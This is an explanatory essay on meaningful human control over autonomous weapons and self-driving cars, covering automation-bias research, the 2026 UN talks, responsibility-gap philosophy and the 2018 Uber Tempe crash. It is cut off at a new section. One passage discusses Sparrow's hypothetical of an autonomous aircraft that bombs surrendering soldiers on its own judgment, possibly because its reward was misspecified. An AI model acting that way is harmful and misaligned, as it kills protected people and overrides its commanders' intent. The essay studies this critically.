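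Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing for it requires asking what the system would do in different circumstances. If a commander would call off an attack because children were near the target, the system must hold back when children are there and must not report children when there are none.

A system can perform well without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. It did well on similar pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A program trained on photographs of enemy lorries on muddy tracks might likewise respond to the mud rather than the lorries. Tracking does not have to be perfect, but somebody must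 decide how reliable it has to be for each use.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks, but assume commanders will allow for this. The commanders accept responsibility for the weapon, but overestimate its accuracy. Nobody meets the tracing condition, although some people have the necessary knowledge and others have accepted responsibility.

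A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and deliberately sends it into a town, the attack is a crime even though it is under her control. Control also does not require constant supervision. A car that cannot cope with cyclists may stay under control on a road closed to them, because the engineers have removed the situation it would handle badly.

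### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. This matters when people disagree. Tesla's rolling stops responded to some drivers' wish to save a few seconds, but not to the reason the law requires a full stop.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, sorts a driver's reasons into moral (such as respecting the rules), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A car can satisfy some of these reasons and fail others, for example by overtaking as smoothly as its driver likes while breaking the speed limit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, from distal ones, which are more general and further removed from the action. Software may track proximal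 reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, identifies a further ambiguity between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. A driver in a hurry has a motivating reason to squeeze past a cyclist. The cyclist's safety is a normative reason to wait, even if the driver doesn't care about it. Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track normative reasons. Otherwise a car that acted on every selfish wish of its owner would count as under meaningful control.

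This is a better account of control, but somebody still has to decide which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a car's software should always obey the traffic rules set by public authority, and sometimes follow unwritten conventions that serve road users, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of either. That seems to put the public's rules first and let the owner choose within them. A maker's wish to send passengers past certain billboards would carry little weight. This ranking is less helpful where the law sets no rule, for example on how many seconds a passenger should lose to make a cyclist safer. It also would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since both sides said they had moral reasons.

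### How well do people supervise machines?

Tracing also depends on whether people can do what the designers expect of them. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in simulators. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid missed six events, the students who had it noticed 59 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. The aid also sometimes told students to do the wrong thing. They followed this advice about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong and the researchers had told them the instruments were completely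 reliable.

Results from students at a simple simulator may not apply to military officers, and a newer experiment suggests that experience with AI affects how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off as knowledge increased. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could make them worse supervisors than no course.

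Drivers also have to resume a task they had stopped doing. In *Take over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but less well, braking more and checking their mirrors less. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang and colleagues, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device such as a phone.

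An average is a poor basis for a safety rule, however, because the drivers slowest to take over are the most likely to crash. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control when there was no emergency. The median response took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, but the slowest took almost 26. At 70 mph, a car covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26. These drivers knew there was no hurry, so they would probably have been faster in an emergency.

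Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. UN Regulation 157, which covers some Level 3 systems, normally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to bring itself to a stop. Most people can take the wheel in that time, but they may not yet understand the traffic around them.

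### An officer who approves targets in seconds

Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve each target and checks little except that the target is a man, as one officer reportedly did with Lavender. The attack would go ahead even if the man were a civil-defence worker. The officer's approval therefore does not make the system any more responsive to the reason for sparing civilians.

The lenient targeting program in the earlier example flagged 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. If officers followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, they would approve attacks on about 13 of the civilian vehicles. The figure could be much lower for trained officers, or higher for tired ones who have no reliable instruments to check the software's advice against.

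The time available also limits what a conscientious officer can do. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 39 vehicles takes 13 minutes. If only one drone is available and it needs ten minutes to reach and properly inspect each vehicle, checking them all takes six and a half hours. A commander who demands 39 decisions in 13 minutes has therefore decided to leave most of the vehicles unverified.

The officer may not meet the tracing condition either. They know that people will blame them for a mistake, but may never have learned the program's error rate. The commander who set the 20-second limit might know both, in which case the attacks could be traced to the commander. More training for the officer would help little if the commander left the limit in place.

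### A loitering munition sent to hunt tanks

In the second case, an officer launches a loitering munition, which circles over a valley and attacks any tank of a particular model. The officer approves the type of target, the area and the duration but, as Anews points out, the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and that otherwise the commander has lost control. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that a commander who follows proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, will use the weapon only where it will behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something through decisions made well in advance, but think he trusts existing procedures too much. Among other things,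 a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, its resistance to hacking and the chance of switching it off in time. Ordering commanders to make these judgments does not ensure that they are able to.

How far the weapon tracks the officer's reasons depends largely on what else could enter the valley. Suppose the software sometimes mistakes a kind of tractor for the tank, and such tractors drive through at random, on average about once every five hours. The chance that at least one appears is about 10 per cent in a half-hour flight but 63 per cent in a five-hour flight. The officer may know exactly what is in the valley at launch, but this knowledge becomes less useful the longer the weapon flies.

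Even a weapon that detected tanks perfectly would miss some reasons to hold fire. The crew might be trying to surrender, or an ambulance might have stopped beside the tank. A radio link would let an officer cancel the attack if someone was watching and the enemy did not jam the link. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders set the terms for an autonomous system before deploying it. A directive for this weapon might limit its flight to 30 minutes and forbid attacks within 200 metres of a road. The directive would give investigators a record of what the commander intended, but the commander would still have to foresee situations such as an ambulance stopping beside the tank.

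### A remote worker who advises a robotaxi

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the company's remote assistants give its cars guidance but do not drive them, and that some work in the Philippines. Later that month, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, and that about half the assistants were in the Philippines.

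Other companies give remote staff more power. Tesla told Markey that its staff could, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi directly at up to 10 mph. None of the seven companies he questioned would disclose how often their cars needed help.

Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much attention each request gets, even if they know the ratio of cars to assistants. Take two hypothetical request rates, with all 3,000 Waymo cars running. If each car asked for help once an hour, for 30 seconds, the requests would keep 25 assistants busy. If each asked twice an hour, for a minute each time, Waymo would need 100 assistants, and its 70 would have to hurry or let cars wait.

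The school bus incident of 12 January shows that a person can make tracking worse. The car had correctly stopped, and drove on only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo says that its software can reject an assistant's advice, but the software did not reject it this time. Without the assistant, the car might have waited too long at some other buses, but it would have acted correctly at this one.

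One remedy would be to let assistants tell a car to wait for a possible school bus but require a second opinion before they tell it to pass. Passengers would lose some time, but a single mistake would no longer be enough to endanger children. As for tracing, an assistant who answers one question about a camera image may not know what the software will do with the reply. The managers who designed the procedure are better placed to understand both the system and their responsibility for it. The public cannot easily check whether they do while the companies keep the request figures private.

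### What official standards require

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that the US Department of Transportation's guidance stopped assuming that automated vehicles need human control, while the Pentagon still required weapons to allow for human judgment.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. American officials have argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A crew defending a ship against missiles may have good reason to leave its gun on automatic. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, so it is hard to tell when a weapon breaks the rule.

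In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch claimed that the Pentagon's AI memorandum of January 2026 "apparently removed" this requirement. The memorandum's text does not support the claim. It ordered the "any lawful use" clauses that Anthropic refused, but did not repeal the directive. The president told the Pentagon in June to update the directive, which would have made little sense if it were no longer in force. A better reason for concern was that the memorandum let officials waive requirements that are not in statute, including the directive's rule on human judgment, to speed up AI projects.

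Congress has required the Pentagon to report deployments of lethal autonomous weapons and changes to the directive, but has not enacted a general standard of human control over these weapons. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic used to select targets, which would help investigators work out who understood what. The draft was not yet law on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include such rules in the annual defence bill.

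Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it would require human supervision and limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Under these rules, an army might be able to use an autonomous munition in a valley for half an hour if it kept civilians out, but could not use a similar weapon to target individual soldiers.

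A UN expert group adopted its own text in early September 2026, after three years of work. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do will struggle to meet the tracing condition, so states could accept the remaining words about human control without accepting much of what makes control possible.

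| Standard | Main requirement | Main question left open | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Which level is appropriate | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it |
| Senate committee's draft | The same, with means to intervene and records of target selection | How closely operators must supervise | None unless enacted |
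| ICRC position | No unpredictable weapons and none that target people; limits on others | How predictable a weapon must be | None; it is a recommendation |
| UN expert group's text | Human control and judgment, as needed to comply with the law of war | How much control that takes | None |

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The expert group's text went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2025, 42 countries called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiating new rules, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later there were 76. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98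 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text weakened during the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

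States agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028. The expert group will also recommend its legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might focus on its shortcomings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

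Military powers differed over whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of this approach. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It also puts European and NATO states in that group, but lists Britain, France and Germany among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, so their exact position is unclear. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

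Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. States banned cluster munitions through a separate treaty in 2008, after failing to agree within the convention. A treaty made outside the convention could come sooner and contain stronger rules, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including some of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

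### Is the idea too vague to regulate by?

Sceptics object that a treaty requiring meaningful human control would let every government decide what "meaningful" means. One army could call a 20-second review meaningful, while another could require ten minutes and a second source. *Meaningful human control* (2021) acknowledges that even authors who want human control over AI often differ about what makes it meaningful.

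One reply is that the law of war already relies on vague words. Attackers must not cause "excessive" harm to civilians and must take "feasible" precautions, and nobody proposes abandoning those rules because commanders disagree about them. This is a fair answer to the claim that vague law is useless, but vague law can still be hard to enforce, since disputes over what counts as excessive harm often go unresolved.

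The other reply is that tracking and tracing give designers a more definite goal. *Meaningful human control* describes them as high-level design requirements and tries to derive more practical properties from them. Researchers have also started to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' sense of control over partly automated cars with measurements of how they behave. This is useful because a driver may feel in control and still react too late.

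The phrase "meaningful human control" is probably too vague to be a rule by itself, but it can help governments choose precise rules. Similarly, a duty to drive at a safe speed is vague, so the authorities add a limit of 30 km/h outside a school. For the loitering munition, a treaty could set a maximum flight time and allow its use only in areas without civilians. Governments could also require an army to tell its officers the error rate of any program whose targets they approve, and a robotaxi company to publish how often its cars request help.

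An organisation could obey rules on human control without exercising much control. If a treaty required an officer to spend ten minutes reviewing each target, the officer could let most of that time pass without examining the target. Inspectors could check for this during an exercise by adding known civilian vehicles to the target list and counting how many the officer rejects.

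## Who is to blame when no one chose the outcome

Suppose a commander blocks the roads into an empty valley to keep civilians out, then sends an autonomous munition over it for half an hour. The munition kills a farmer who came in by a footpath. Nobody chose to kill him. When his family ask who is responsible, they may mean several different things.

People who ask who is responsible for a death may want to know what caused it, who deserves blame, or who can explain what happened and why. Anything that helped bring about the death is causally responsible for it, even a weapon or a falling rock. A person who owes them an explanation is answerable. If a car's brakes fail and it kills a cyclist, the driver is a cause of the death and the mechanic who fitted the brakes carelessly is to blame. The garage owner owes the family an explanation, even if she was on holiday at the time.

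People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they knew what they were doing, or were at fault for not knowing, and if they could have acted differently. A mechanic who didn't know that the brakes were faulty has a good excuse if no inspection would have revealed the problem, but not if he skipped the inspection.

A responsibility gap exists when harm seems to call for blame but no one meets these conditions. Many blameless harms, such as a death by lightning, are not gaps, because nothing about them suggests that anyone should take the blame. The farmer's death is harder to classify because it looks like a killing.

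### Matthias's learning machines

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He says the manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. You are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

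Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning in use. He imagines a robotic dog that experiments with different ways of walking, finds that galloping saves battery power, and injures a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents told it to gallop around the flat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and control over it.
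2. A machine that learns in use will sometimes do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the things it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concludes that society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

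The second step is true of particular acts but much less so of kinds of act. Someone who fires a rifle into the air over a crowded town can't predict whom the bullet will hit, but we blame them for taking the risk. The dog's manufacturer knew that it would try out new movements in homes with children, and could have capped its speed. Matthias replies that statistics about how well machines usually work don't guarantee that a particular machine won't make an error. That is true, but people can be to blame for taking a risk without being certain of the result. He also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, though he calls this "a different point".

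Matthias's argument is stronger when the risk was reasonable. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this leads to more false alarms, so some healthy patients will receive a frightening diagnosis. If the program saves many lives and its users know its limits, the programmers have probably done nothing wrong. But then the false alarm seems to be bad luck rather than a responsibility gap. Matthias himself says that when an accident is nobody's fault, society doesn't assign responsibility and bears the cost collectively.

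Robotic cars also fit his second step less well than his own examples do, because their neural networks generally don't retrain themselves on the road. A network may still behave unexpectedly in an unfamiliar scene, but the developer had a chance to test that version before releasing it.

### Sparrow's argument about war

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks there is nobody to charge here:

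1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if it is typically impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer is not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander is not responsible for it either.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that learn from experience and act on something like reasons of their own. It does not cover every autonomous weapon in use today. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray.

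He bases his first premise on respect for the enemy. He says we treat people like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why it was done. He adds that war crimes trials would be impossible if no one could identify the people responsible.

The relatives seem to have a claim to an answer more than to someone to blame, since an officer could explain a death without being at fault. Sparrow's premise can also rule out the weapon that would kill fewer people. Suppose an army can defend a town with artillery that will kill 50 civilians or an autonomous weapon that will kill 5, but it can hold someone responsible only for the deaths from the artillery. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) ask whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly, and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral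 question. Sparrow could answer that the autonomous weapon might come to kill more than 5, because armies take less care when nobody expects to be punished.

### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers who have not been negligent. First, if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. Second, the more the weapon learns for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control it. He compares them to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their adult children do.

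Unlike parents, the developer chooses the training data, tests the aircraft in a simulator and sells it to an army. Suppose the developer trained the aircraft by rewarding it for every enemy soldier killed and forgot to penalise attacks on soldiers who were surrendering. The developer may not have foreseen this particular bombing, but should have foreseen that something like it could happen. A warning to the army doesn't excuse that mistake unless it is specific enough for a commander to act on.

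Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for a choice the machine made. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. A commander can, for example, decide not to deploy the weapon.

How much blame the commander deserves depends on what the commander knew. Suppose tests show that the aircraft wrongly attacks surrendering troops on one mission in 1,000. A commander who knows this and orders 500 missions accepts a chance of about 39 per cent of at least one such attack. The commander chose that risk, though not the attack itself, and deserves blame if a safer weapon would have achieved the same goal. If the developer concealed the test results, the developer deserves most of the blame.

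Some people would close any remaining gap by having the commander accept responsibility in advance, as Arkin's operators do when they type their names to authorise a mission. Signing can make the commander answerable, but not blameworthy for an outcome they had no way of foreseeing. It could even be unjust if a general pressed a junior officer to sign for a weapon neither understood.

### Can the machine be responsible?

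Sparrow argues that someone is morally responsible only if we could punish or reward them, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us to sympathy. Sparrow believes machines will never meet these conditions. If they did, he adds, we would have to care about their deaths as we care about soldiers' deaths, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether there could be reasons to punish a sufficiently sophisticated robot.

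Sparrow therefore places autonomous weapons between tools and people, and compares them to child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot but doesn't understand the act well enough to be fully responsible, and the commander doesn't fully control the child. The comparison supports his claim that there can be decisions without responsibility, but it weakens his conclusion, because we do blame the adults. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. Sparrow could reply that the crime was using the children, not each killing they committed. Even so, an army could similarly be guilty of sending out an unpredictable weapon.

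In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard rejects the idea of an intermediate kind of agent. He calls it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. In his view, what looks like the machine's decision is a human decision carried out later. He summed this up as "no killer robots, just us" in a 2017 blog post, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*. He returned to Sparrow's argument in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), a piece for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre.

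The charge of incoherence seems too strong, since a dog can choose to bite without being morally responsible for it. Robillard's argument is stronger for existing weapons, which are much more like delayed instructions than like dogs. Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect*, accepts that another objection to these weapons, that they fail to respect the enemy's humanity, works in its strongest form only if the robot itself does the killing. But Robillard's "us" can be a large group. One engineer chooses the training data, another sets a threshold, a manager approves the release and an officer launches the weapon.

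Sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce it. If two people push a boulder onto a road, each of them may be fully to blame for the resulting crash. Blame is harder to assign when each person acted reasonably given what they knew. An organisation may then be to blame for failing to combine what its members knew, because it had information and power that none of them had alone.

### Is there a gap at all?

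Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes demanding explanations and trying to correct behaviour, as well as blaming. Even if nobody deserves punishment, we can still ask the developer for reasons and have the machine changed. This is a good answer to people who think autonomous machines leave us with nothing to do after a death, but it is less satisfying to someone who thinks the death was a wrong and somebody deserves blame for it.

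Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there is a responsibility gap, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that some harms are blameless and that we can indirectly blame people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators for the others. They think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk morally acceptable. This usefully directs attention to the machine before anyone dies, but somebody must still decide which risks are acceptable.

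Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) that the dispute is less about machines than about an older question of what responsibility is. Some philosophers think whether someone is responsible is a fact that doesn't depend on how anyone feels, and that blame should follow that fact. Others think our practices of blaming and forgiving help determine what responsibility is. Tigard's answer will appeal more to the second group.

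Even if no one deserves blame, people may want to punish someone. John Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). As robots cause more of the harm that people used to cause, victims will still want retribution, but there will be fewer people who are suitable targets for it. Compensation may not satisfy victims, because they want a wrongdoer to suffer. Danaher warns that this could lead to scapegoating, but he also sees an opportunity for people who want criminal justice to rely less on retribution.

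### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human is likely to be blamed when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it.

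One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was shut. Early accounts put much of the blame on them and gave less attention to the misleading light.

The idea is easy to overuse, because the person nearest to an accident is sometimes the one most at fault. To tell whether they are, we have to examine how much they could have known and done.

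### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber robotic test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel of the modified Volvo to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

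| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Drove on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane | Drove on at about 45 mph |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
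| 1.5 | An unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The same | Left autonomous mode as the driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber did train its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators they encountered them routinely.

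Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking. It gave the software time to check the danger and the driver time to act, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

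By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Uber later removed the delay and raised that limit.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two systems. In a simulation by Volvo, the standard system avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy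 and also found that the Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to make the two systems compatible.

The remaining candidate for blame was the driver, whose phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

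Uber, her employer, had made her inattention less likely to be noticed. It had put two people in each test car until the autumn before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. Streetsblog reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the drivers' job would be.

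### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability. Its vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the event an accident and described it as "a crash that was predictable and avoidable".

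In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That November, the county attorney had still not decided whether to charge the driver, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

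| Party | Control | Knowledge | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Could have braked or steered if she had been watching | Knew that phones were banned and that she was the backup | Lost her job; criminal conviction |
| Uber's engineers | Chose how the software tracked people and when it braked | Knew about the delay and the disabled Volvo system | No criminal charges |
| Uber's managers | Decided how many people sat in each car and how closely to supervise them | Knew that some drivers used their phones | No criminal charges; Uber reorganised its safety work |
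| Arizona's officials | Could have reviewed Uber's safety plans before allowing tests | Had not required Uber to submit any | No penalty; the state suspended Uber's tests |
| Herzberg | Could have waited or used a crosswalk | Could have seen the headlights, though drugs may have impaired her judgement | Died |

The driver fits Elish's idea only in part. She had real control over the outcome, knew the rule about phones and broke it for most of an hour, so she deserves some of the blame. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber nevertheless relied on her attention as the last effective protection against a fatal crash. The criminal courts rightly held her responsible for her own conduct, but no one for the decisions that had made it so dangerous.

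Several of those decisions had sensible reasons. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous, and other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's test vehicles 25 times in about 18 months. But the decisions removed one protection after another. Suppose a car has four independent safeguards, each of which misses one danger in ten. All four will miss the same danger only once in 10,000 times, but if a company removes three of them, the remaining one will miss it once in ten.

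Somebody at Uber should have considered these decisions together, but the company had no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations was supposed to manage safety as well. This is a good case for blaming an organisation, since the company as a whole had the knowledge and the power to prevent the crash, even if no single engineer had both.

The Uber crash is a weak example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. But the engineers could have predicted that it would sometimes reclassify an object, and they had decided what the car would do when that happened. If Uber had left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and put two attentive people in the car, and a well-tested network had still failed in a way that no reasonable test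 would have revealed, it would be much harder to find anyone to blame, though Uber would still have owed Herzberg's family an explanation.

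## How the law assigns liability for crashes and strikes

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the Tempe crash, and more than five years before the safety driver pleaded guilty. Someone often pays for a death long before anyone decides who was to blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, and it comes in four main kinds:

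- Negligence makes people pay for harm that they cause by failing to take reasonable care.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defect in its product causes.
- Strict liability makes someone pay for harm however careful they were.
- Criminal liability lets the state punish someone, usually only if prosecutors prove that the person meant to do wrong or was seriously careless.

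These kinds of liability overlap. Product liability is largely strict in Europe, but a plaintiff in the United States who claims that a car's design was defective often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence.

After a crash, only the party that controls the software can correct it. If the law makes someone else pay, the payment will lead to better software only if that person can recover the money from the developer or switch to a competitor.

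### Britain's self-driving entity

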